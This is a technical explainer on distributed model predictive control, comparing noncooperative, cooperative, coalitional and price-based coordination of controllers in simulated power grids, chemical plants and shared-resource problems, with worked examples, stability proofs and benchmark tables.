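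Noncooperative control still did much better than standard AGC, which had nearly three times the control cost of centralized control and took more than 400 seconds to restore the tie-line flow. AGC first raised generation in both regions, which pushed the flow far from its schedule. The predictive controllers lowered generation in region 1 at first and raised it sharply in region 2, where the demand was. Tests on this network alone would have given an operator good reason to adopt noncooperative control.

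The third case adds a flexible AC transmission system (FACTS) device, which changes the effective impedance of the tie line and so redirects power. Region 1's controller operates the device as well as its own generation. Demand rose by 25% in both regions. Under noncooperative control, the system was stable but oscillated heavily and took nearly 400 seconds to recover, compared with less than 80 seconds under cooperative control with one iteration.

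The device seems to cause conflict because its effect enters the two regions' power balances with opposite signs in the model's equations, so any power it adds to region 1 is taken from region 2. It can shift up to 0.195 units, more than three quarters of one region's increase in demand. In the model this shift is immediate, while region 2 has to respond through a governor and a turbine with time constants of 25 and 10 seconds. Region 1's objective includes its own frequency and the phase difference between the regions, but not region 2's frequency.

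| Network | Change in demand | Noncooperative | Cooperative, one iteration | Cooperative, five iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | +25% in region 2 | 18% | 0.3% | About 0% |
| Four regions | +25% in region 2, −25% in region 3 | Unstable | 26% | 3.7% |
| Two regions with device | +25% in both | 211% | 28% | 2.3% |

The percentages show the performance loss relative to centralized control. They can be compared fairly within a row but not between rows. Venkat and colleagues present the third case as the first network with a device added, but the parameter tables in the 2006 report show different generators, a less stiff tie line and a sampling interval of 1 second instead of 0.1. The device may therefore explain only part of the rise from 18% to 211%. The number of regions alone also cannot explain why the four-region network was unstable.

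### How far the simulations apply to real grids

All of these results come from simulations. The model is linear and combines each region's generators into one generator and its loads into one load. Linear models are standard for AGC because it normally handles small disturbances, but the disturbances here were deliberately large. Venkat and colleagues chose the size of the change in the two-region test to show the effect of the input limits. They wrote that a real change that large would lead operators to curtail AGC and start emergency measures such as disconnecting customers. The four-region case therefore shows that competing controllers can destabilize a plausible model of a grid, not that a real grid would behave this way after losing or gaining a quarter of its demand.

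Researchers have had little opportunity to observe this failure in operating grids. *Data-driven Communication and Control Design for Distributed Frequency Regulation with Black-box Inverters* (2025) describes slow correction of the area control error as the traditional approach and lists distributed MPC among the proposed strategies.

Simpler controllers have caused comparable oscillations. NPTEL's *Transient Stability*, a course text, describes a line that joined the northern and southern parts of the western US network in 1964. A 0.1 Hz oscillation appeared immediately, and the line opened more than 100 times in its first nine months. Engineers added some damping by modifying the governors of hydroelectric turbines. In 2016, the frequency in China's Yunnan province oscillated for a long time during a test of running its grid asynchronously from the rest of the southern network. Liu, Zhang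 and colleagues identified the hydroelectric units' governors as the direct cause because they were reinforcing the oscillation instead of damping it. *Countermeasures and Experiments on Ultra-Low Frequency Oscillation of Yunnan Power Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) examined remedies including adjusting the dead zones, the small frequency deviations that governors ignore.

These cases confirm that feedback controllers can destabilize a real grid they are meant to steady. They are weaker evidence about competition, since governors follow fixed rules and don't forecast or optimize. The August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, which Venkat's dissertation uses to illustrate the hazards of decentralized control, is even less relevant. Overloads spread from region to region as parts of the network shut down. Venkat blames the divided control structure for preventing emergency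 action, but a failure to act together is different from controllers driving one another into oscillation.

Germany provides better evidence for the milder problem, in which the system is stable but wastes resources. Suppose one region is short of 100 MW while its neighbour has 80 MW too much. If each corrects its own error, one raises generation by 100 MW and the other lowers it by 80 MW. If the surplus can flow across the border, a single increase of 20 MW is enough. The web page *Imbalance Netting* describes how German operators introduced this kind of coordination to avoid activating reserves against each other. In March 2010, Germany's energy regulator ordered all four transmission operators to take part, and Bundesnetzagentur's *Grid control cooperation* (2010) forecast permanent savings of hundreds of millions of euros. According to The Power Brief's *Powering Europe together* (2026),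 the European version has produced more than €3.5 billion in benefits since 2011, and its common project costs were about €100,000 last year.

The disturbance in the four-region simulation was of this type, with equal and opposite changes in demand in neighbouring regions. Total demand did not change, so generation did not have to change if the line could carry the difference. The controllers changed generation because their objectives included restoring the original flows.

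### Recent work on predictive frequency control

Later work on distributed predictive control for this problem often makes stability a design requirement. *Load Frequency Control of Multiarea Interconnected Power System* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that aims to improve economic performance while guaranteeing stability under input limits. In Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden's *Low-Complexity Distributed Predictive Automatic Generation Control with Guaranteed Properties*, local controllers treat the effects of the tie lines as disturbances to reject, and the design guarantees stability without a shared objective.

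The grid is also gaining batteries, solar plants and wind farms, which connect through inverters and can change their output much faster than a steam turbine can. Dall'Anese and colleagues expect data centres to take part in AGC too, by adjusting their consumption. They see an opportunity to make some of the slow corrections about as quickly as the governors act. But separately tuned regions stay stable partly because these corrections are slow. Dall'Anese and colleagues argue that a controller can safely use the extra speed only if its design accounts for the network's coupling, dynamics and limits. Delays also matter more at these speeds. In the inverter plants they cite, commands take 9 to 750 milliseconds to arrive, and such delays can destabilize a control loop that would otherwise be stable.

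## Two reactors and a separator with one shared objective

Cooperative controllers stabilized the four-region power network even when they exchanged plans only once per sampling interval. Stewart and colleagues proved in 2010 that the approach works for any finite number of controllers and any strength of coupling, provided the system is linear and several other conditions hold. They tried it on a simulated chemical plant with three controllers.

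### The plant and its controllers

The plant turns a raw material, A, into a product, B, in two reactors in series. Some of the product reacts further to form an unwanted by-product, C. The mixture flows from the second reactor into a separator, which boils off a stream richer in unreacted A. About 99% of this stream returns to the first reactor.

| Controller | Its inputs | Main quantities in its own objective |
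|---|---|---|
| First reactor | Feed flow, heating | Level, temperature |
| Second reactor | Feed flow, heating | Level, temperature |
| Separator | Recycle flow, heating | Level, fraction of B |

The recycle stream couples all three units. In normal operation it carries 66.2 kg/s into the first reactor, compared with 8.33 kg/s of fresh feed. If the separator's controller reduces the recycle by 5 kg/s, the first reactor's controller can raise the fresh feed only to 10 kg/s. This replaces a third of the loss, so the level in the reactor eventually falls by about 1.3 metres. The change then passes through the second reactor and back to the separator.

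The separate objectives also fit the task poorly. B forms in the reactors, but only the separator's controller gives substantial weight to the fraction of B. In the test, the target for this fraction changed. Under noncooperative control, helping to reach the new target would barely have improved the reactor controllers' own objectives.

### How the controllers agree on plans

Under cooperative control, all three minimize the weighted cost of the whole plant,

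V = ρ₁V₁ + ρ₂V₂ + ρ₃V₃,

where the ρᵢ are the weights. At each sampling moment, the controllers do the following:

1. Each controller takes its previous plan, drops the action it has just applied and adds a zero at the end.
2. The controllers exchange these plans and their current states.
3. Each controller finds the plan that minimizes V when it changes only its own inputs and the others' plans stay fixed.
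4. Each controller moves a fraction wᵢ of the way from its old plan to the new one. The fractions are positive and add up to 1, so each of the three might move a third of the way.
5. If time remains, the controllers exchange the updated plans and repeat steps 3 and 4. Otherwise, each applies the first action of its plan.

The partial moves in step 4 matter because controllers with a common goal can still overcorrect if each responds fully to the same error. Suppose the earlier plant with three controllers, x⁺ = 0.9x + u₁ + u₂ + u₃, has the shared cost (x⁺)² + 0.2(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²). If x = 1 and all inputs start at zero, each controller's best reply is −0.75. If all three made that full move, x⁺ would be −1.35 and the cost would rise from 0.81 to 2.16. If each moves only a third of the way, to −0.25, x⁺ is 0.15 and the cost falls to 0.06.

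### Why no round raises the shared cost

The proof is short. Take two controllers with plans u₁ and u₂, and let u₁* and u₂* be their best replies under the shared objective. After step 4, the new pair of plans is

w₁·(u₁*, u₂) + w₂·(u₁, u₂*).

This is a weighted average of two proposals, and in each proposal only one controller has changed its plan.

First, V is convex, or bowl-shaped, so its value at an average of two points is at most the average of its values at those points:

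V(new plans) ≤ w₁·V(u₁*, u₂) + w₂·V(u₁, u₂*).

Second, each controller could have kept its old plan, so its best reply can't raise V. This means V(u₁*, u₂) and V(u₁, u₂*) are both at most V(u₁, u₂). Since w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, the right-hand side is also at most V(u₁, u₂), the value of V before the round.

The second step fails under noncooperative control. There, u₁* minimizes V₁, and it may raise V₂ by more than it lowers V₁.

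In the small two-state plant with coupling c = 4, the controllers' plans moved away from the equilibrium when each controller minimized its own cost. The table compares the sum of the two costs in that exchange with the sum when both controllers minimize it. In both cases, the plans start at zero, the deviations are 1 and −1, and each controller moves halfway in each round.

| Rounds | Total cost, separate objectives | Total cost, shared objective |
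|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 5.06 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 210 | 0.22 |
| 10 | About 13,300 | 0.164 |

The lowest possible total is 0.162. The plant and the step size are the same in both exchanges.

### From a falling cost to a stable plant

This proof covers only the exchange of plans within one sampling interval. To show that the plant itself is stable, Stewart and colleagues use V as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and lower after every time step. If such a quantity exists, the plant has to approach its target.

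Suppose the controllers have just applied the first actions from plans with a forecast cost of V. If the model is exact, the plant is now where the plans predicted. Each controller drops the action it has applied, which removes that step's cost from the forecast, and adds a zero input at the end of its plan. The zero input doesn't raise the forecast cost, because the end-of-horizon term already covers the cost of letting the plant settle without input. For example, if the plant is x⁺ = 0.9x with q = 1, a deviation of 1 has a total cost of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … ≈ 5.26 as it dies away, so the weight p is 5.26.

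The next exchange starts from these cheaper plans, and no round can raise their cost. Therefore

V(next step) ≤ V(now) − cost of the current step.

Since V can't fall below zero, the cost of each step must shrink toward zero, and the deviations shrink with it. The full proof shows that they shrink exponentially, but it needs two more constraints on the plans. Near the target, the size of a plan must stay in proportion to the deviation, so that a tiny deviation can't trigger a large response. If part of the plant is unstable without control, the plans must also bring that part to zero by the end of the horizon.

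The closed loop is stable regardless of how many rounds the controllers run, even if they stop after one or skip the optimization and follow their old plans. This is an advantage over some designs with a central coordinator, which have to converge before they produce a plan the plant can use.

If the controllers continue for long enough, their plans approach those of a centralized controller. Suppose that the plans settled somewhere else. Because V is convex, a small move straight toward the centralized plans would lower it. That move consists of a change to controller 1's plan and a change to controller 2's plan, and at least one of these changes would lower V by itself. The controller concerned would already have made it, so the plans can't have settled there. (If the controllers share a limit, such as a fixed supply of steam, that limit may forbid either change on its own, and the plans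 can get stuck.)

When every controller has the objective V, the centralized optimum is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Cooperative controllers still only find best replies to one another, but changing their objective has moved the equilibrium to that optimum.

### What the proofs assume

The results depend on several conditions:

- The plant is linear and the controllers' models are exact. Stability also holds if the controllers have to estimate the state, as long as the estimation errors die away.
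- Each controller has its own input limits, which don't depend on the others' inputs. The permitted inputs form a convex set, so any average of two permitted inputs is also permitted.
- Every input carries a positive cost, and the controllers can bring every unstable part of the plant under control.
- All controllers use the same weights, and each knows how its inputs affect every unit's objective.
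- Each controller reports its plan truthfully and then applies it.

The last condition is easy to satisfy when one operator installs all the controllers, but harder when each controller has an owner who still cares about the original objective. In the small plant with c = 4, the optimal inputs are 0.27 and −0.27, and each controller's own cost is 0.081. If controller 2 applied −0.09, its cost would fall to 0.016, while controller 1's would rise to 0.729. The algorithm does not prevent this, so agents that keep their own goals need a different kind of guarantee.

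In 2007, Rawlings and Stewart listed model errors and lost or late messages among the unsolved problems. They expected that wrong information about other controllers' plans could destabilize the plant, and suggested the plant's earlier decentralized controllers as a possible backup if communication failed. An operator would have to test this backup carefully, because decentralized control was unstable in two of the three plants they compared.

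### Costs in the simulations

For the plant with two reactors and a separator, the costs after the change of target were as follows.

| Control | Cost | Increase over centralized control |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 1.76 | – |
| Cooperative, ten rounds | 1.94 | 10% |
| Cooperative, one round | 3.12 | 77% |
| Noncooperative | 4.69 | 166% |
| Decentralized | 185 | About 10,400% |

Most of the improvement came from better information, since noncooperative control alone reduced the cost from 185 to 4.69. The shared objective then removed more than half of the remaining loss with one round and about 94% of it with ten. An operator who saw only the first improvement might reasonably have stopped there.

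That would have been a mistake in two of the plants in the 2007 comparison, which used results from Venkat's dissertation. One of those plants was a different model of a reactor and separator.

| Plant | Centralized | Decentralized | Noncooperative | Cooperative, one round | Cooperative, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation column | 1.72 | Unstable | Unstable | 6.35 | 1.74 |
| Reactor and separator | 2.00 | Unstable | Unstable | 2.13 | 2.01 |
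| Mathematical example | 1.78 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 2.03 | 1.80 |

Noncooperative control was usable in one reactor-separator model and unstable in another, so the type of equipment is a poor guide to whether it will work. Cooperative control was stable in every case, as the theory predicts, but stability doesn't guarantee good performance. After one round, its cost for the distillation column was 3.7 times that of centralized control. Rawlings and Stewart found that the number of rounds needed depends strongly on how the units interact.

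All of these figures come from simulations of linear models. They confirm the proofs and show how large the differences can be, but they don't test the assumptions.

### The price of cooperation

The basic method requires every controller to communicate with every other. If each sends its plan separately to all the others, three controllers need 6 messages per round and ten controllers need 90. The reactor plant takes a sample every 0.1 seconds, so with ten rounds per sample, the controllers would have to optimize and exchange plans 100 times per second.

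The layout of a plant can reduce how much its controllers need to communicate. Where material flows in only one direction, a controller needs only the predicted states of the units just upstream and the planned inputs of the units just downstream. It can leave more distant effects to the controllers in between. In a recycle loop, each unit affects every unit in the loop, including itself, so their states have to be calculated together. Rawlings and Stewart therefore proposed full communication within each recycle loop and reduced communication elsewhere. In the plant with two reactors and a separator, the loop includes all three units, so their proposal would not reduce communication.

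Cooperation also requires the controllers to disclose their states, models and objectives. Within one company, this mostly means copying parameters, but between companies those parameters could reveal costs, spare capacity or priorities that an owner would rather keep private. The proofs hold for any positive weights ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃, so they don't help the owners agree on which weights to use.

More cooperation can make control less reliable when the models are poor. *Coalitional Control* (Fele, Maestre and Camacho, 2017) describes simulations in which densely connected controllers were more sensitive to errors in their models of how the units interact. When those errors were large, fully decentralized control could be more robust. This does not contradict the stability proof, which assumes exact models.

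### Coalitions that form where coupling matters

Coupling often varies over time, so a permanent link between two controllers may be useful only occasionally. In coalitional control, the controllers regroup as conditions change. Each controller first measures its state and evaluates its performance. Then either a supervisor or the controllers themselves decide which communication links to switch on. Controllers that can reach one another through these links form a coalition and optimize their inputs together. They don't communicate with other coalitions, whose influence they treat as a disturbance.

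A link is worthwhile only if the improvement in control outweighs the link's drawbacks, which can include battery use, computing time or an owner's reluctance to share data with a particular partner. Fele and colleagues point out that when such drawbacks matter, a single coalition of all the controllers is seldom the best arrangement.

Finding the best arrangement is difficult because eight controllers can be divided into coalitions in 4,140 ways, and ten in 115,975. Practical methods use approximations, limit the size of coalitions or reconsider the links less often than they update the inputs. Stability is also harder to guarantee, especially when the controllers form coalitions on their own and none of them knows much about the whole system. One safeguard is to change links only after checking that the system will stay stable. Without this check, strong coupling between two coalitions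 could cause the same problems as strong coupling between two decentralized controllers.

Coalitions can also use payments to persuade members to join. One rule for setting these payments is the Shapley value, which credits each member with the average amount it adds to the coalition over all the orders in which members could join. Fele and colleagues tested this rule in a simulation of eight electricity users with their own generation and storage. Coalition members could exchange electricity and buy from the grid through the member with the best tariff.

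Over the simulated day, coalitions lowered the average price for seven of the eight users, in one case by 24%, compared with using storage and the grid alone. The eighth user's average price rose by about 1.5%, even though the coalitions used a standard rule for sharing the gains. The simulation assumed that the users knew their demand and generation five hours ahead.

### Fewer rounds of exchange

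Other researchers have tried to remove the repeated rounds. Kong, Longo and colleagues (2017), in *A Divide and Conquer Approach to Cooperative Distributed Model Predictive Control*, start from the same kind of model as Stewart and colleagues but group its state variables by which controller's inputs can affect them, rather than by the unit they describe. Each group then develops independently of the other controller, and only the shared objective connects the two groups.

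For example, suppose an output is the sum of an effect a from controller 1 and an effect b from controller 2. Its squared deviation is a² + b² + 2ab, and only the term 2ab requires the controllers to coordinate. If each controller brings its own group to zero, this term also disappears over time, so the controllers can ignore it and calculate their inputs in parallel, with only part of the plant's state and no rounds of exchange. Kong and colleagues proved that the plant is stable under certain conditions on the cost functions. The controllers can no longer use one effect to cancel the other, but they can add rounds of exchange to approach the performance of centralized control.

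A second method keeps the centralized optimum but does more of the computation before the plant starts. Saini, Brahmbhatt and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Iteration-Free Cooperative Distributed MPC through Multiparametric Programming*. In a linear plant with input limits, each controller's best reply follows a linear formula within each region of states and plans, so a computer can work out all the regions and formulas in advance. During operation, solving the controllers' formulas together gives the point that repeated rounds would have approached, with only one exchange of information per time step.

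The right combination of regions is hard to find because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units. The most successful version checks only the regions used at the previous time step and their neighbours. If it finds no solution there, it returns to repeated rounds. Saini and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random plants for each number of units.

| Units | Rounds at the busiest time step, on average | Ordinary rounds | Rounds with stored formulas | One exchange, neighbouring regions only |
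|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 9.9 s | 0.07 s | 0.21 s |
| 3 | 34 | 24.9 s | 0.52 s | 0.51 s |
| 4 | 50 | 54.5 s | 3.3 s | 0.76 s |
| 5 | 66 | 77.6 s | 12.8 s | 2.9 s |

The last three columns give average computing times for a simulation. Repeated rounds with stored formulas were faster with two units, but the new method was clearly faster with four or five. These times leave out communication delays, and including them would favour the new method further. But the test required extremely precise agreement between rounds, and a real controller could stop much earlier. The plants were also small, with two states and one input per unit, a horizon of three steps and no unexpected disturbances.

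This method reduces the number of messages but not the amount of information disclosed. To solve all the formulas together, a controller needs every unit's formulas, and it can then calculate every unit's inputs. This is close to giving each unit a copy of a centralized controller.

### Nonlinear plants

Real reactors are nonlinear, and Stewart and colleagues had to linearize their plant around its normal operating point. In a nonlinear plant, the shared objective may not be convex, and averaging two good proposals can then produce a bad one.

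Suppose that two units must together supply an output of 1, but running both at once is wasteful. Let the shared cost be (1 − u₁ − u₂)² + 8u₁u₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. With both units off, the cost is 1. Each controller's best reply is to run its unit at 1, which would reduce the cost to zero if the other stayed off. If both move halfway, to 0.5, the cost rises to 2, even though the controllers have the same objective and complete information.

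A simple remedy is to adopt only the single proposal that most reduces the shared objective function. Chanfreut, Maestre and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative nonlinear distributed model predictive control with dissimilar control horizons*, use a supervisor that searches for the best mixture of old and new plans. It can always keep the old plans, so the objective function never increases. They proved this for successive rounds and time steps, and also proved that the controllers always have a permitted plan available. These guarantees are weaker than those for linear plants. An objective function that never increases does not by itself prove stability, and a nonconvex one can have several local minima, so the plans may settle at one that is worse than the centralized optimum.

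Their method also lets a controller with less computing power freely choose fewer of its future actions. After the last of these, it follows a mixture of its old plan and a fixed control rule. In a simulation of three masses connected by springs, the first controller always chose 10 actions. When the second chose 8 and the third chose 20, performance was about the same as when both chose 20. Going from 8 to 12 actions helped more than going from 20 to 24.

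Unequal horizons therefore save computing time, but they don't reduce the other requirements of cooperation. Chanfreut and colleagues assume that every controller knows the state of the whole system and can communicate with all the others. The supervisor that combines the controllers' plans also needs the shared objective and a model of the whole system.

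## Two plant units drawing on one limited steam supply

Even controllers that all minimize the same cost can settle on a poor plan if they share a limited resource. In the textbook *Model Predictive Control*, Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl give the example of several units in a chemical plant that draw steam from one source. Its capacity is fixed, so how much one unit may take depends on how much the others take. Control engineers call such a limit a coupled constraint. The proof that cooperative controllers reach the centralized optimum doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each controller has its own separate limits.

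### How controllers with one objective get stuck

Let u₁ and u₂ be the steam flows to two units. Each unit would ideally use 1, but only 1 is available in total. Both controllers minimize

V = (u₁ − 1)² + (u₂ − 1)², with u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1.

The best plan is an equal split, (0.5, 0.5), with a cost of 0.50. Suppose the current plan is (0.8, 0.2), with a cost of 0.68. Controller 1 can't raise u₁ because no steam is left, and lowering u₁ would increase the cost if u₂ stays the same. Controller 2 is in the same position. Moving 0.1 from unit 1 to unit 2 would lower the cost to 0.58, but this requires changing both inputs at once, and each controller changes only its own.

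Without the shared limit, at least one of the two changes would have helped by itself. Raising u₂ to 0.5 would reduce the cost to 0.29, but it would bring total steam demand to 1.3 units, which exceeds the limit. Lowering u₁ to 0.5 keeps demand within the limit, but by itself it raises the cost to 0.89.

The controllers can get stuck at any division that uses the whole supply, even (1, 0), where the common objective is twice its optimal value. All these divisions are Nash equilibria, so a common objective no longer guarantees that the only equilibrium is the best plan.

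The split they reach depends on where they start and how far each controller moves per round. If unit 1 is already using 0.6 when unit 2 starts up, the best replies are 1 for unit 1 and 0.4 for unit 2. If each controller moves halfway to its best reply, they reach (0.8, 0.2) and stay there. If both units start at zero and move halfway, they reach the equal split in one round. But if controller 1 moves 80% of the way and controller 2 moves 20%, they again reach (0.8, 0.2).

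### A stable plant that misses its targets

Stewart and colleagues note that cooperative control remains exponentially stable under coupled constraints but is no longer optimal. The plant still returns to its target, though perhaps not by the best route. The stability proof still works because averaging two permitted pairs of plans gives another permitted pair. The proof also requires the target to leave some capacity unused, so the limit stops mattering once the remaining corrections are small.

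The loss can be permanent if the controllers also calculate the targets for their inputs under a shared limit. Suppose that

y₁ = u₁ + 2u₂,
y₂ = u₂,

and that the outputs should be 1.5 and 0.5. Inputs of (0.5, 0.5) would achieve this exactly with the available steam. But if the controllers start at (0.8, 0.2), the outputs are 1.2 and 0.2. Both controllers would now use more steam if they could, and neither can improve the result by using less, so both outputs stay 0.3 too low, even though the plant is perfectly steady. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl recommend calculating these targets centrally when the input limits are coupled.

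### Letting both controllers plan the shared inputs

Stewart and colleagues' remedy is to let each controller optimize the steam flows of both units, along with its own other inputs. A single proposal can then shift steam from one unit to the other. Starting from (0.8, 0.2), both controllers would propose (0.5, 0.5) and reach it in one round. Stewart and colleagues proved the general result that the plans converge to the centralized optimum.

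However, this makes each controller's problem larger. Suppose each unit has five inputs, one of which is steam. With two units, each controller plans six inputs instead of five. With ten units, it plans 14, and each optimization takes about 22 times as much work because the arithmetic grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs. Each proposal also covers all 14 inputs, so the controllers have to send nearly three times as much data.

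The method therefore suits plants in which only a few inputs share a limit. Even there, Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their general version can make controllers plan more inputs than necessary. If all the inputs share limits, every controller has to solve the whole plant's problem, so the work is barely divided among them.

### Dividing the steam directly

Another approach is to add a coordinator whose only task is to divide the resource. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl consider this natural from an engineering perspective because plants commonly have a dedicated control system for steam or power. Such a coordinator is also much easier to design than a centralized controller for the whole plant.

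*Decomposition Methods*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Boyd, describes two ways to do this. In the first, the coordinator gives each unit a share of the steam. Each unit optimizes within its share and reports how quickly its cost would fall if it had more. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, these rates are 0.4 and 1.6, so the coordinator moves steam to unit 2. If each move is a tenth of the difference between the rates, the shares become 0.68 and 0.32, then about 0.61 and 0.39, and approach the equal split. The shares never add up to more than the supply, so the units can use them at any time.

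### Setting a price

The second way, dual decomposition, uses a price instead of shares. The coordinator announces a price λ per unit of steam, and each unit minimizes its own cost plus what it would pay:

(uᵢ − 1)² + λuᵢ.

Each unit's best choice at price λ is uᵢ = 1 − λ/2. At a price of zero, each unit's request is 1, so the total is twice the available supply. At a price of 1, each request is 0.5, which is the optimal plan. This price also measures the value of additional steam. Raising the supply from 1 to 1.1 would lower the best total cost from 0.50 to about 0.405, or by nearly 1 per unit of added steam.

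The coordinator doesn't know the units' costs, so it has to find the price by trial. After each round, it changes the price in proportion to the excess demand:

λ⁺ = λ + α·(u₁ + u₂ − 1),

except that the price can't fall below zero. The units' total demand is 2 − λ, so the excess demand is 1 − λ. Substituting this gives

λ⁺ − 1 = (1 − α)·(λ − 1).

Each round multiplies the distance from the right price by 1 − α. The price therefore converges only if 1 − α is between −1 and 1, which means 0 < α < 2. The table shows the total demand in each round if the price starts at zero and neither unit can use a negative amount of steam.

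| Round | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1 | 1.06 | 2 |

With α = 2.5, the price jumps between 0 and 2.5, and the units together alternate between requesting twice the supply and requesting none. The coordinator also has to change the price in smaller steps when more units respond to it. For n units like these, α must be below 4/n.

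A price accounts for the effect of each unit's steam use on others, so the units can keep their own objectives and keep their costs private. But this works only if they respond to the price as the method assumes. If the price is just a number in a calculation, a unit that optimizes only its original objective can ignore it and take 1.

If the units actually pay for steam, a unit can gain by holding back its demand to keep the price low. For example, if unit 1 knows how unit 2 responds, its best choice is to use only a third of the steam, which lowers the price from 1 to about 0.67. Unit 1's cost, including its payment, falls from 0.75 to 0.67, but the total cost without payments rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

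### Plans that need more steam than there is

With α = 0.5, the price moves steadily toward the right value, but total demand exceeds the supply in every round. If the controllers ran out of time after round 4, their total demand would still be about 6% too high. Scheu, Marquardt and colleagues (2011) note in *Report on extensive assessment of the developed coordination mechanisms, including case studies* that most dual decomposition methods likewise don't produce a permitted plan until the prices are optimal.

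One correction is to scale the demands down. For flows through a network, Boyd divides each flow by the ratio of demand to capacity on the most overloaded link along its route. In the steam example, this gives the equal split at once, but only because the units are identical. In general, scaling gives a permitted plan, but not necessarily the best one.

Another option is to set the price as if there were less steam. If the coordinator aims for a total of 0.9 with α = 0.5, demand falls to 0.97 by round 4, which the real supply can cover. If the rounds continued, demand would settle at 0.9, and the cost would be 0.605 instead of 0.50. Giselsson and Rantzer, in *On feasibility, stability and performance in distributed model predictive control* (2013), adjust the size of this safety margin until its effect on the optimal cost is within a set bound. Their controllers can then stop early and still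 stay within the limits.

A third option is to enforce the limit separately. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) describes one design in which a coordinator slowly adjusts the price while a faster override keeps total use within the limit.

### Prices in 2,400 test problems

*Numerical benchmarking of dual decomposition-based optimization algorithms for distributed model predictive control* (Yfantis, Wagner and Ruskowski, 2024) tested four ways of updating prices on 2,400 randomly generated problems. Each problem had 5, 10, 20 or 50 subsystems, which planned 10 to 20 steps ahead and affected one another only through the two to five resources they shared. Yfantis and colleagues set the limit on each resource up to 20% below what the subsystems would have used without it, so they could not all follow their preferred plans.

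The simplest method was the price update described above, with a step size that depended on the largest overload so far. Two others used results from earlier rounds to choose better prices. The fourth, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), gives each subsystem a price and a suggested amount for each resource, and discourages large swings by penalizing the subsystem for using a different amount. A run counted as successful if it converged within 500 rounds.

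| Method | Successful runs | Average rounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple price update | 81% | 43 | 35 s |
| Bundle method (earlier rounds) | 58% | 274 | 228 s |
| Quasi-Newton method (earlier rounds) | 98% | 43 | 38 s |
| ADMM | 99% | 62 | 52 s |

The averages cover only successful runs, which makes the simple update look better than it was. Its success rate was about 86% with five subsystems but only 63% with 50, while ADMM solved every problem with 50. In one of these large problems, the simple update made the prices oscillate so strongly that the final plans exceeded the limit on one resource. Yfantis and colleagues attribute this to the aggressive step size, which also made the method fast when it worked.

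With its usual update, ADMM could settle on prices that kept the subsystems within the limits only while the penalty was in place. Without the penalty, the subsystems used too much at the same prices. Yfantis and colleagues therefore used a modified version of ADMM in the comparison.

Nearly all of the reported time was communication, which Yfantis and colleagues assumed would take 0.8 seconds per round. For the simple update, communication accounts for about 34 of the 35 seconds, so a faster network could help much more than faster computers would. They consider the approach suitable only for slow systems, such as chemical plants or power systems. They tested whether prices converge for a single planning problem, but did not study whether the controlled plant stays stable.

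In a simulation of an irrigation canal with four sections, Scheu and colleagues also found that convergence took many rounds. The controllers exchanged information only with their neighbours and used up to 100 rounds per decision, which was feasible because they made one decision every four minutes. Using different step sizes for different limits sped up convergence, but in more complicated cases the method sometimes stopped converging after several decisions.

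Coordination may also take more time than its benefits justify. *Coalition Formation with Limited Information Sharing for Local Energy Management* (2026) describes a simulation of ten buildings that could coordinate their energy use through ADMM. Coordinating all ten lowered the average cost per building by about 4%, from €496 to €475, but took nearly 15,000 rounds per time step. At 0.8 seconds per round, each decision would take more than three hours, but the controllers planned only two hours ahead. Coalitions of at most six buildings, formed with limited information, achieved a third of the savings with about a tenth as many rounds.

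## Controllers that keep their own goals but hold to announced plans

Controllers with separate goals can share a plant without destabilizing it. The failures under noncooperative control arose when each controller could revise its plan without limit in response to the others. Farina and Scattolini (2011), in *Distributed non-cooperative MPC with neighbor-to-neighbor communication*, proposed a scheme in which each controller minimizes only its own cost function but has to stay close to a plan it has already announced. They proved that the plant converges to its target under certain conditions. The controllers communicate once per time step, with no rounds of negotiation, and need no model of their neighbours' subsystems.

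### Announced plans and permitted deviations

In its simplest form, with one state per subsystem, the state of subsystem i develops as

xᵢ⁺ = aᵢ·xᵢ + bᵢ·uᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ·xⱼ,

where the sum runs over the neighbours j and cᵢⱼ is the strength of the coupling. Each controller announces a reference trajectory x̃ᵢ for the next N steps and commits to keep its actual state within a distance eᵢ of it. Its neighbours can then split the influence they receive into two parts:

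cᵢⱼ·xⱼ = cᵢⱼ·x̃ⱼ + cᵢⱼ·(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ).

Controller i knows the first part in advance and can plan around it. It doesn't know the second part, but this can never exceed |cᵢⱼ|·eⱼ, so the controller treats it as a disturbance of limited size, much as an autopilot treats wind. At each time step, every controller does the following:

1. It plans its inputs as if its neighbours will follow their announcements exactly. The resulting forecast is its nominal trajectory.
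2. It keeps the nominal trajectory close enough to its own announcement that the actual state will stay within eᵢ even if the neighbours deviate as much as they may.
3. It applies the first planned input, plus a local correction that pulls the actual state back toward the nominal one.
4. It adds the final state of its new plan to the end of its announcement and sends this one state to the neighbours it affects.

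A controller therefore extends its announcement but never rewrites it. It can still change its next few steps, but only within the bound.

This restriction restores the proof of stability that fails for unrestricted noncooperative control. During a time step, all the announcements are fixed, so one controller's choice can't change the problem another is solving. Minimizing each cost separately then also minimizes their sum, although no controller calculates it. At the next step, every controller could continue its old plan, because the announcements it relied on still hold. The sum therefore falls at every step, as the shared cost did under cooperative control, and the plant approaches its target.

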